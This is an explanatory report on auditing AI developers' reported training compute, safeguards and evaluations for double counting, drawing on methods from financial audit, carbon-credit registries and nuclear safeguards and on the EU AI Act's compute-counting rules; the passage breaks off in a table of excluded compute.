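# Auditing AI developers' reports of compute, safeguards and evaluations for double counting

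## What developers report and how one asset is counted twice

AI developers report how much computing they used to build a model, how they protect it against misuse and which tests they ran before release. Regulators, investors and customers rely on these reports, but Kumari noted in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most capable ("frontier") systems as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists computing resources, safety tests and mitigations among the things a verifier could check, and holds that self-reporting does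 not replace external verification.

Double counting means crediting one asset or activity more than once, whether in two claims, periods or categories, or by two claimants. Each entry may be true: the classifier exists, the test took place, the chips ran for three weeks. The error appears only when someone adds the entries up or mistakes the second for something new. Researchers have published little specifically on double counting by AI developers, and the clearest real overlaps are ones the developers disclosed themselves.

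### Compute, safeguards and evaluations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the arithmetic that sets them. Developers measure this arithmetic, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Training runs on AI chips (GPUs), and one chip used for one hour is one GPU-hour. Chips rarely run at their rated speed, so converting GPU-hours into FLOP also requires the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that the workload achieves.

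Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, give all of these for a model from the Italian company Engineering Group. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, took about 235,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which peak at 312 trillion operations a second, at 21% utilisation:

235,000 × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

Three shorter stages bring the total to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. The authors present this as the model's cumulative training compute, meaning all the compute that the applicable rule attributes to a model. They conclude that the model is not subject to the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties, which start at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 175 times higher.

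Anyone can check that the multiplication is correct, but the report alone gives an outsider no way to confirm the hours or the utilisation used in it. The report also lists roughly 12,000 GPU-hours for one middle stage that ran for seven days on 64 chips, which could supply only 10,752 GPU-hours in that time. An auditor would ask about the difference, although rounding probably explains it and it barely changes the total.

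A compute figure also needs a stated scope. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, plots several models by training compute and warns that the points cover different training stages. The point for one rival, MiniCPM5 2B, covers a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of a middle training stage and leaves out the pre-training before it. The point for the report's own model covers pre-training, fine-tuning on worked examples and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), but no reinforcement learning. Somebody who copied the numbers without the notes would be comparing compute for different parts of training.

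A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure to prevent harm from a model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or a limit on who gets access. Developers usually describe safeguards in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's claim to have applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to both. OpenAI puts the models in different risk classes (Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, Sol does not), so it is unclear whether the claim refers to one set of safeguards or two. "Strongest yet" is also a comparison with earlier releases, so readers need a list of the safeguards on the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to tell what OpenAI added.

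An evaluation is a defined test of a particular model version under stated conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a wide range of pre-deployment evaluations, including tests of whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate AI research. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected one of the stated conditions. The card had given a limit of one million tokens, but the model had worked with an unlimited budget. The same questions with a different token budget are a different evaluation, and a register that listed only the test's name would not show the difference.

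A developer makes a milestone claim when it states that it has delivered a certain amount of compute, a safeguard or an evaluation by a deadline.

### Five forms of double counting

The simplest form of double counting includes one asset in two claims, for example when the compute used to generate synthetic text is reported in full for each model trained on it. *It's All Training* (2026) avoids this by dividing the 6,144.6 GPU-hours used to produce its final corpus among the four models trained on it, about 1,536 each. Reporting the full amount for every model would have brought the total across the four reports to about 24,600 GPU-hours, four times the compute used, while leaving it out of all four would have omitted that compute. The paper points out that each further model that uses the corpus reduces each model's share, so a figure that was correct at publication can become outdated.

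Commitments also overlap. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside assessors would work within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI added that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. One programme may well satisfy both promises, and OpenAI was open about the link. A regulator who marked each promise as met and then reported two programmes would be counting the same programme twice.

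Work that runs past the cut-off date between two reporting periods can be counted twice. A test campaign that starts in December and ends in January can be listed as "completed" in two annual reports. Rescoring an evaluation can also lead to double counting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in February, reported results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. In March Anthropic lowered the best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01% because a better cheating detector had flagged nine more answers. Anthropic wrote that it had marked those answers as wrong instead of running the evaluation again, and that it had re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. Without that note, someone counting evaluations month by month could easily have recorded a second run.

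A developer might also claim a pre-existing asset, one that was in place before the period or commitment for which it is claimed. For example, a company might announce a classifier as a protection for its new model when that classifier has already screened requests to the old one for a year. Or it might release a checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights at one moment in its development, under a new name as the product of a new training run. The nearest public controversy concerns buildings. In March 2026, Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) relayed an allegation from a Guardian investigation that facilities behind Britain's AI pledges may not be new investments. The allegation comes from a newspaper, not an auditor, and it also raises the harder question of additionality, which is whether an investment would have happened without the pledge.

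One activity can belong to two categories, typically safety and capability. A round of reinforcement learning may teach a model to follow instructions better and to refuse dangerous ones, and the developer may enter the same GPU-hours in full under both "safety compute" and "product development". The categories can be hard to separate even in good faith. According to ITPro, Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, will analyse models during training runs both for debugging, which is ordinary engineering, and for alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. A 60/40 split between the categories would be debatable, but it would still count the work only once, while entering the full amount in both would double the total.

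Finally, two organisations can count the same asset. A cloud company and the developer that rents its chips may each report the same cluster. Similarly, the evaluation group METR is to run two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Both organisations could truthfully list these, METR as its own work and OpenAI as assessments of its models. A regulator who added up the two lists would then count four assessments instead of two.

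### Reuse that the developer discloses

Most of these examples are harmless in themselves, because reuse is normal engineering. Continuing from a checkpoint takes less compute than starting over, and a good classifier can protect several models. Reuse becomes double counting when the developer presents a reused asset as new work, or when a total includes it twice.

In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in a single system card as two configurations of one model, which made clear that there was only one new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 is provided without the relevant ones to a small number of trusted partners. Results for one configuration do not necessarily apply to the other, since a test of what Mythos 5 can do with safeguards lifted does not measure how well Fable 5 blocks the same request. Summaries can also be mistaken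 for separate work. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) condenses the safety evaluations and safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and points readers to the full card, so the two pages describe one body of work.

In a parallel case from official statistics, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) widened its definition of digital infrastructure in 2026 to include data-centre buildings and hardware, among other things. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* reported that this raised the 2025 total from £3.6bn to £11.2bn, although almost none of the increase was new money. The ONS said it was not identifying any investment outside its existing data. Without that statement, the reclassification would look like a building boom.

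In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the pre-training documentation of 41 model entries. They credited a later release with an earlier release's disclosure only where the developer said explicitly that the details still applied. This rule also suits an auditor, because it leaves the developer to state what it reused. Their results show why the rule is needed. Only two of the 41 entries met the full criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run, though some others gave GPU-hours or budgets without enough detail about the method or training stage.

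### Thresholds pull one way and milestones the other

A developer that reports compute to a regulator often has reason to report too little, because staying below the threshold at which duties begin saves money and avoids scrutiny. Ciarfaglia and colleagues also had a second reason to prefer a low figure, since they advertise EngGPT2 as efficient. Nothing suggests that they understated it, and they had no need to, because their figure was below the threshold by a factor of 175. Milestones and pledges give developers a reason to report too much. A company that has promised a certain amount of safety compute or a certain number of evaluations looks better with a larger figure, which it can easily get by counting something twice.

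The same company may face both at once, before different audiences. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that the records new state laws require can now be used to check what a company tells investors, customers and the public, and that discrepancies bring litigation and regulatory risk. Comparing the records with those statements would be useful to an auditor.

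A hypothetical example shows how one record can mislead in both directions. A developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then derives two models from the final checkpoint, using a further 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Model A and a further 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Model B.

| In units of 10²⁴ FLOP | Model A | Model B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Further training plus the shared base | 11 | 9 | 20 |
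| Work the chips performed, base included once | – | – | 14 |

Under a rule that attributes inherited compute to each model, Model A has 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crosses a threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer reports only the further training, the figure is 5 × 10²⁴ and the model appears to fall below the threshold. If the same developer claims credit for total compute by adding 11 × 10²⁴ for Model A and 9 × 10²⁴ for the other model, it reports 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips performed only 14 × 10²⁴, because the sum counts the inherited compute twice. Model A's figure is correct for the threshold but causes an error in the sum, so an auditor cannot judge a compute figure without knowing what it is used for.

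This requires two tests, which financial auditors call existence and completeness. An existence test checks that each entry in the report corresponds to a real chip, safeguard or test run. A completeness test starts from independent records, such as job logs and invoices, and checks that the report includes everything it should. A careless existence test can miss double counting, because both entries correspond to something real. To catch it, the auditor has to record which chip, safeguard or test run each entry corresponds to and look for repeats.

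### How much an outsider can verify

The best direct evidence on these claims comes from a small study. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined whether readers could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released alongside each claim. Chaudhury graded the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric built for the purpose. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test protocol was incompletely described, or the context of the evaluation was inaccessible.

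Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and the figure should be treated with that caution. The rubric is Chaudhury's own, not an accepted standard. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share faults, which would widen it further. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from model cards and benchmark reports on a three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported. Safety claims had the lowest share, at 26.3%. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, but in both, most claims fell short of the standard used.

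A claim that outsiders cannot verify may still be true. Brundage and colleagues stress that developers keep many details of safety and security confidential for legitimate reasons, and an auditor with access to those details might confirm much of what an outsider cannot. Chaudhury's study grades claims on whether a reader can check them, but it does not measure double counting. A developer could publish an evaluation with its full protocol and list it under two commitments, and readers could reproduce it in both places even though it had been counted twice.

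## Registers and matching tests that expose duplicates

To find duplicates, an auditor has to put all of a developer's claims in one place and compare them. The auditor can do this with a claims register, a table that gives each asset one identifier and lists every claim that relies on it. Financial auditors, carbon-credit programmes and nuclear inspectors all keep similar records, and their methods have known strengths and weaknesses. Applying these methods to AI developers is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a trial.

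### What the register records

A register can start with seven columns. The identifier is the developer's own label for the asset until the auditor replaces it with a permanent one after matching. The owner is the organisation that holds the asset, which for rented chips is the cloud company. The version is the release of the asset that the claim is about. The first-use date is the day the asset first went into use, which may be long before anyone announced it. The amount needs a unit, such as GPU-hours or evaluation runs. The period is the reporting year or quarter to which the developer assigns the asset. The last column lists the claims that the asset supports.

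For anything stored as a file, the version column also holds a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single character in a file gives it a different one. An auditor can compare hashes to check whether two classifiers are the same file without opening either.

Carbon registries use much the same columns. *Supplementary Information for Assessment of Emissions Unit Programmes* sets out the criteria of ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, for credits that airlines may use to offset their emissions. Each credit should have a unique serial number and an identified owner, and the registry should show the credit's country and sector of origin, its vintage and its project's registration date.

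Register entries can change, and an honest change can look like a new asset. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has rules for this in its nuclear inspection system, which it calls "safeguards" (unrelated to AI safeguards). When a plant renames a batch of nuclear material, the operator reports a decrease under the old name and a matching increase under the new one at the same time, so the total stays the same. A developer that renamed a classifier could likewise close the old row and open the new one together. The IAEA also requires every correction to identify the entry it corrects. Under that rule, the entry for Anthropic's lowered BrowseComp score would refer to the February run.

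The IAEA's codes for the origin of a measurement would be useful too. "M" means that the plant measured the batch itself, "T" that the figure comes from an earlier measurement at the same place which nobody has repeated, and "L" that it was measured elsewhere. With a similar code, an auditor could see whether a developer ran an evaluation on the new model or carried the result over from an older one.

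### Four matching steps

A developer's submission usually has one row per claim, and matching turns it into a table with one row per asset. The auditor first runs the tests that need no judgement, and people then review the doubtful cases.

1. **Exact identifier.** The auditor looks for the same job number, chip serial number or evaluation run number in more than one row. This finds simple repeats, but misses any asset that has two names.
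2. **Hash.** Two rows with the same hash describe the same file, whatever the developer calls it. The weakness is that any change to the file defeats the test. Saving a model's weights in a different number format is enough, so a different hash does not show that a model is new. GPU-hours have no hash, although the log of a training job does.
3. **Overlap in time and amount.** The auditor sorts the remaining rows by cluster and date, then flags pairs that overlap in time and have nearly equal amounts. This is the main test for compute, where two departments may have recorded one run under different names and rounded it differently.
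4. **Near-match for human review.** A program scores the remaining pairs for similar names, descriptions, dates and amounts. A person reads the highest-scoring pairs and asks the developer for the underlying records.

Settling exact matches first reduces the number of false alarms to review, which matters because the number of pairs grows quickly as entries are added. A register with 1,000 entries contains 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. A computer can compare all of them, but if it wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand, somebody would have to read about 500 false alarms. When a reviewer clears a pair, the register should include the reason so that next year's auditor doesn't have to review it again.

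Financial auditors already work on whole populations in this way. In its guidance on responding to assessed risks, *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) says that computer-assisted techniques can sort transactions by specific characteristics or test an entire population instead of a sample.

### The conservation rule

Matching shows which claims rely on the same asset. The auditor then needs a rule for deciding whether the developer has claimed too much of it:

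*The shares of one asset allocated to claims of the same kind may not exceed 100%.*

The shares claimed of the same item must add up to no more than 100%. In *It's All Training*, four models are each assigned a quarter of the GPU-hours behind their shared text, which adds up to exactly 100%. If a fifth model used the same text and its report claimed 20% while the four earlier reports still claimed 25% each, the total would be 120%, and someone would have to reopen the earlier entries.

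Claims are "of the same kind" if a reader could sensibly add them together. GPU-hours used for safety and for product development are of the same kind, because both count toward the company's total. Two models' threshold figures are not of the same kind, because nobody should add them together, and both may include a shared base model in full if that is the rule.

A sum below 100% is allowed because part of an asset may not support any claim. It is still worth asking about if the developer has a reason to underreport.

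Some assets cannot sensibly be split. If one outside assessment satisfies two commitments, assigning half to each would suggest that neither was met. The register can record an amount of one and list both commitments in the last column, as it should for OpenAI's embedded assessments.

### A register with six entries

The following register is invented. A developer has promised new safeguards, safety compute and evaluations for two consecutive years, and submits six entries.

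| Entry | Identifier | Owner | Version or hash | First use | Amount | Period | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLF-07 | Developer | 9f3a… | 14 Mar 2025 | 1 classifier | 2025 | New safeguards |
| 2 | SHIELD-2 | Developer | 9f3a… | 2 Feb 2026 | 1 classifier | 2026 | New safeguards |
| 3 | JOB-114 | Cloud company | – | 22 Dec 2025 | 245,760 GPU-hours | 2025 | Safety compute |
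| 4 | RUN-03 | Cloud company | – | 22 Dec 2025 | 246,000 GPU-hours | 2026 | Safety compute |
| 5 | EV-31 | Developer | Model A, v1.0 | 3 Feb 2026 | 1 evaluation | 2026 | Evaluations |
| 6 | EV-32 | Developer | Model A, v1.1 | 17 Feb 2026 | 1 evaluation | 2026 | Evaluations |

The exact-identifier test finds no matches because all six labels differ. The different labels alone don't indicate dishonesty, since two teams that keep separate lists would produce the same result.

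The hash test matches entries 1 and 2. SHIELD-2 is the same file as CLF-07, which was already in use in March 2025, so the developer has claimed an existing asset as a new safeguard for 2026. The first-use date in entry 2 is probably the date of the announcement.

Entries 3 and 4 have no hashes, but they share an owner and start date, and their amounts differ by only 0.1%. The match is suspicious but not conclusive, because a developer could run two equal jobs at once. The auditor asks the cloud company, which replies that it rented the developer one cluster of 512 chips for 20 days, from 22 December to 10 January. That cluster could supply at most 512 × 24 × 20 = 245,760 GPU-hours, so the two entries must describe the same run. Ten of the days fell in 2025 and ten in 2026, so the correct entry is 122,880 GPU-hours for each year.

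A human reviewer flags entries 5 and 6 as possible duplicates because they have similar labels and describe the same test two weeks apart. According to the logs, the developer tested two versions of the model, so the auditor counts them as separate evaluations.

The developer's submission reported a total of two new safeguards, 491,760 GPU-hours and two evaluations. The corrected register has one new safeguard and 245,760 GPU-hours, and still has two evaluations. Most of the reduction is in 2026, which now has half the compute claimed for it and no new safeguard.

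### Cash in two banks at once

The run over New Year is an AI version of a problem accountants face when money is moving between accounts at the end of a financial year. Suppose a company has €1 million in Bank A. On 31 December it writes a cheque for that amount and pays it into Bank B, which credits the deposit at once. Bank A does not deduct the money until the cheque clears on 3 January. If the company also waits until January to record the withdrawal, its year-end accounts show €1 million at each bank. Accountants call this kiting when it is deliberate. According to a glossary from the publisher McGraw Hill, kiting depends on the "float", the time a cheque takes to clear.

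Auditors look for kiting with a transfer schedule. According to AccountingTools' *Bank transfer schedule definition*, the schedule lists the details of every transfer into, out of and between the client's banks, and each transfer's withdrawal and deposit should fall in the same reporting period. The €1 million would appear on one line with a December deposit and a January withdrawal. Neither bank's statement would reveal the problem by itself, since each is accurate.

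A cut-off test checks that each transaction is recorded in the right period. Thomson Reuters' *Interbank Transfer Cutoff* worksheet tells auditors to review records for a reasonable time before and after the year end, normally five business days each way. Five days is enough for cheques, but a training run can last for months. A transfer schedule for compute would therefore have to include every job that was running on the cut-off date, however early it began, and every cluster that moved from one project or customer to another around that time. For each, it would show when the chips stopped being counted under the old project and when they started being counted under the new one.

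Auditors also check whether items in transit arrived. McGraw Hill's *Auditing the Financing/Investing Process* describes a clothing company whose bank reports a balance of €1,854,890. The company adds €497,815 in deposits that the bank has not yet credited and subtracts €572,715 in cheques that have not yet cleared, which gives €1,779,990. The auditor then looks for those deposits in a "cut-off" statement covering the days after the year end. Similarly, if a developer counts an evaluation in December but says its results are still being processed, the auditor can look for the results in January's logs and check that the January report does not count the evaluation again.

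### Vouching, tracing and the limits of a sample

Auditors call the existence test vouching and the completeness test tracing. Course notes from Masomo Msingi give the example of a stocktake, where the auditor picks some items from the records to find on the shelves (vouching) and some from the shelves to find in the records (tracing).

Vouching exposes a duplicate when two entries lead to the same job log, even if the entries look different. Tracing is the better protection against a developer that leaves out a training run to stay under a threshold. The auditor should get records such as job logs directly from whoever produced them. McGraw Hill's textbook illustrates this with the fraud at the Italian company Parmalat, which relied on a fictitious bank confirmation for €3.95 billion.

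Checking every entry against its source, which auditors call vouching, takes time, so they often vouch only a sample. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Sampling works well for finding false entries. If 5% of the entries in a large register are false, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

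The IAEA uses a formula for finite stocks that gives the same answer:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *n* is the sample size, *N* the number of items, *D* the number of bad items and *β* the chance the inspector will accept of missing all the bad ones. With 1,000 items, 50 of them bad, and a 5% chance of missing them all, *n* is 58.2, which rounds up to 59.

The method fails for duplicates because each entry in a duplicate pair can be true on its own, so the auditor can notice the problem within the sample only by drawing both. In a sample of 100 entries from 1,000, the chance of drawing both entries in a given pair is (100 ÷ 1,000) × (99 ÷ 999), or about 1%. For the sample of 59, it is about 0.3%.

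Even when there are many duplicates, a small sample is unlikely to contain both halves of a pair. If the 50 bad entries form 25 duplicate pairs, the same sample of 59 that had a 95% chance of catching a false entry has only about an 8% chance of containing a complete pair. To have a 95% chance of drawing both halves of one particular pair, the auditor would need to sample 975 of the 1,000 entries.

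Auditors can catch more duplicates by searching the whole register for a match to each sampled entry. Drawing either half of a pair is then enough to find it, so a 10% sample catches a given pair about 19% of the time. That still misses about four pairs in five. Once the register is in a computer, searching for matches to the other 900 entries takes very little extra work, so matching should cover the whole register. Auditors still need sampling to test whether the entries are true, since an invented evaluation that appears only once has no duplicate to match.

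### Carbon credits and the second claimant

A carbon credit normally represents one tonne of greenhouse gas that somebody has avoided emitting or removed from the air. Credits have no physical form, so the market depends heavily on its registers. ICAO distinguishes several ways of counting the same tonne twice, and they have close equivalents in AI.

| Error | With carbon credits | With AI claims | What exposes it |
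|---|---|---|---|
| Double issuance | A programme issues two credits for one tonne | A developer enters one test campaign as two evaluations | Hashes of the results, or overlap in time and amount |
| Double use | Someone uses the same credit twice | A developer uses one evaluation for two commitments that each required a new one | The same identifier under both commitments |
| Double claiming | Buyer and seller both count the tonne | An assessor and a developer both list one assessment, and a regulator adds the lists | A comparison of the two organisations' registers |

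Serial numbers deal well with double use, but they don't by themselves reveal double issuance, because two credits issued for the same tonne have different, valid serial numbers. ICAO therefore asks programmes for separate procedures to ensure that they issue only one credit per tonne and that only one organisation holds or cancels a credit at any time. A developer's run numbers have the same limitation, so an auditor who checked only that each number appeared once would miss a run registered twice under different numbers.

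Double claiming is harder to find because each organisation's own records can be correct. The usual solution in carbon markets is a corresponding adjustment. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and sells 40 of them to an airline, it adds the 40 back to its own emissions account and counts only 60 towards its national target. Under ICAO's criteria, airlines should only use credits from countries that have promised in writing to account for them properly. Gold Standard (2024), a carbon-credit programme, explains that one way an authorised credit can qualify is if the host country has already made the adjustment.

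A regulator could apply the same idea to rented chips. Suppose a cloud company supplies 1 million GPU-hours, and a developer rents 600,000 of them. If both report all the hours they supplied or used, the sector's total comes to 1.6 million. The regulator could instead have the cloud company count only 400,000 toward the total and list the other 600,000 as transferred to the developer.

Both parties also have to agree on when the transfer happens. In *Avoiding Double Claiming*, a help page from ERS, another carbon programme, the host country may choose whether the triggering "first transfer" is a credit's authorisation, issuance or retirement. If the cloud company deducted GPU-hours when it sent the invoice and the developer added them when it ran the job, hours around the New Year could be counted in both annual totals or in neither.

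In the carbon system, a country makes its promise before the airline uses the credit, but the proof comes only later, in the country's national reports. ICAO therefore asks programmes to compare those reports with the credits airlines used, and to have procedures for compensating for or replacing any tonne counted twice, including when a country withdraws its promise. A written agreement between an AI developer and its assessor about who counts what would have the same gap and need the same follow-up.

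### Chips that are somewhere else during the count

Carbon registers track credits that exist only as entries. Nuclear inspectors have physical material to count, and they compare it with the books through a material balance. Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is everything received, Y is everything removed and PE is the closing stock, as physically counted or measured. The part in brackets is the closing stock expected from the records. MUF, "material unaccounted for", is the expected stock minus PE.

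Suppose a data centre begins the year with 10,000 chips, records 2,500 arrivals and removes 700. It should have 11,800. If inspectors count 11,500, then either 300 chips are missing or they never existed because somebody entered a delivery of 300 twice. The auditor can't tell which from the balance alone, but knows how large an error to look for. The IAEA also matches each shipment leaving one site with a receipt at another, and if a delivery were entered twice, only one shipment would match the two entries.

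The IAEA treats separate items differently from loose material. For items such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For powders and liquids, some difference is normal because measurements are imprecise. The expected uncertainty ranges from 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant to 25% at a separate waste store. Chips are items, so their count should agree exactly. A FLOP total is more like loose material because it depends on an estimate of utilisation, so the auditor has to decide in advance how much difference to accept.

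Allowing a small difference between totals can hide a duplicate. If an auditor accepts a 5% difference on a total equivalent to 10 million GPU-hours, a 400,000-hour run counted twice would pass. The IAEA calls the same tactic "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), where someone hides a removal of nuclear material within the normal measurement error. Auditors therefore still need to match individual entries when the total balances.

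A site that is short of material can also borrow some from a neighbouring site for the day of the inspection, so that inspectors count it at both places. The IAEA responds with simultaneous inspections, visiting two or more sites at the same time or within a short period. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead use random inspections at short notice. These depend on the operator submitting its operating data in almost real time, so that inspectors have a recent record to compare with what they find.

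Chips are easier to borrow because nobody has to move them. A cloud operator can assign a cluster to one customer in the morning and another in the afternoon, and show it to an auditor under both names. A useful count would need reliable chip identifiers and would record which customer and project each chip was assigned to at a single moment across all sites.

### Where software breaks the comparison

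All of these methods assume that an asset can be in only one place, or belong to only one owner, at a time. This is true of cash, uranium and chips, and carbon registries enforce it by rule, but it isn't true of software. A developer can easily copy a classifier to a thousand servers, and inspectors who visited two sites simultaneously would find a real, working copy at each. A simultaneous count, which exposes borrowed assets, therefore can't show that a classifier has been counted twice. The auditor has to find out when the developer made the classifier and what work went into it.

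One safeguard can also properly serve several models. A classifier that screens every request to three models protects each of them fully, so it would be meaningless to add the coverage up to 300% or to credit each model with a third of a classifier. The conservation rule should apply to the number of safeguards built and the money or compute spent on them, while the register separately lists the models they protect. Otherwise, an auditor might push developers into building three mediocre classifiers when one good one would be enough.

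Tests of a shared or older safeguard raise a similar question. Under the Australian standard for financial auditing, an auditor may rely on earlier evidence about an internal control if the control has not changed since the last test and does not address a significant risk. The auditor must still retest it at least once every three years. A regulator could let developers reuse safety tests on similar terms, although three years looks far too long because models and methods of attack change within months.

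Duplicates in software also last longer than a kited cheque, which inflates the accounts only until it clears. A developer can reintroduce an old classifier under a new name after several years, so a cut-off test around a single year-end would miss it. The register has to keep hashes and first-use dates from every earlier period, including those of assets the developer no longer uses.

Evaluations and safeguards also have no natural unit. A carbon credit is one tonne by definition, but a test campaign with 40 sets of questions could count as one evaluation or 40, and a classifier that the developer retrains every week could count as one safeguard or 52 a year. No matching test can settle which count is right, and a developer that chose its unit after making a pledge could meet almost any target without entering anything twice. A regulator therefore has to define the unit before developers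 submit any claims. Compute has standard units, such as GPU-hours and FLOP, but someone still has to decide which compute belongs to which model.

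## Rules for what counts as training compute

Before an auditor can check a compute figure, someone has to decide which work it should include. Besides training the final model, the developer probably used its chips to generate synthetic text, train trial versions and test the results. In the EU, the rules for what to count are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products.

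The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's powers to inspect models and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The 2025 text appears to be the current one. At the start of May 2026, it was still the only version on the European Commission's page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published at the end of July, dates guidelines on these models to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. But it describes the same threshold as the 2025 text, and the second date is exactly a year after the original, so a dating error seems more likely than a revision. An auditor should still check the Commission's page before relying on any version. The EU also amended the AI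 Act in July 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also answered common questions about compute thresholds and modified models.

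### Two thresholds with two definitions

As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For this test, developers count only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For that threshold, developers must count cumulative training compute, which includes much more.

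For example, a developer might use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic text for it. The model's training compute is 8 × 10²⁴ under the narrow definition and 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the cumulative one. Both figures are correct, but anyone who compared the narrow figure with the systemic-risk threshold would conclude that the model was below it.

The version of the rules a developer followed also matters. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final guidelines, gives the draft's threshold for general-purpose models as 10²² FLOP. EngGPT2, at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, would have been above the draft threshold but is below the final one.

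### Work that developers have to count

For the cumulative figure, the Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It did not try to write a complete list of what counts, because training methods vary and change quickly.

Training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the 10. If generating them took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the samples were equally long, counting only the 10 it kept would reduce the reported figure to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

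Developers may, however, leave out failed experiments in synthetic data generation if they discard the results. These experiments are not always easy to distinguish from the 90 rejected samples. A developer that generates ten batches of text and throws away nine could describe the nine as rejected candidates or as failed experiments, and would report much less compute under the second description. A sensible test is whether the developer produced all ten batches in order to choose among them. A plan written before anyone saw the results would be better evidence of this than an explanation written afterwards.

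The annex also has no provision for dividing the compute behind a dataset among several models. Under the Commission's rule, the total for each of the four models in *It's All Training* would apparently have to include all the GPU-hours behind their shared corpus, rather than a quarter of them, unless the corpus was public.

A developer that starts from an existing model's weights also has to include the compute that produced them. The same applies when it merges models, for example by averaging their weights. The annex does not cover merged models that share an ancestor, so the ancestor's compute could easily be counted twice. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two versions of it each took a further 1 × 10²⁴. Each version has a cumulative figure of 7 × 10²⁴. If the developer merges them and adds these figures, it gets 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, although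 the chips performed only 8 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Counting the shared base once seems the better reading, since the Commission asks for the compute that trained the weights and the base was trained only once.

The count continues after a model goes on sale, because the Commission considers the model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include anything the same provider does to the model afterwards. A provider that expects to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to keep monitoring its compute, because a later update could take the model over the threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

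### Work that developers may leave out

The annex lists six kinds of compute that developers need not include. The checks in the last column are suggestions for an auditor and do not come from the Commission.

| Excluded compute | What it is | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public synthetic data | Generating text or other data that anyone can obtain | Who generated it, and when it became public |
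| Diagnostic work | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Whether the developer later trained on the results |
| Exploratory research | Experiments that helped only through what people learned from them | Whether any weights or data from them ended up in the model |
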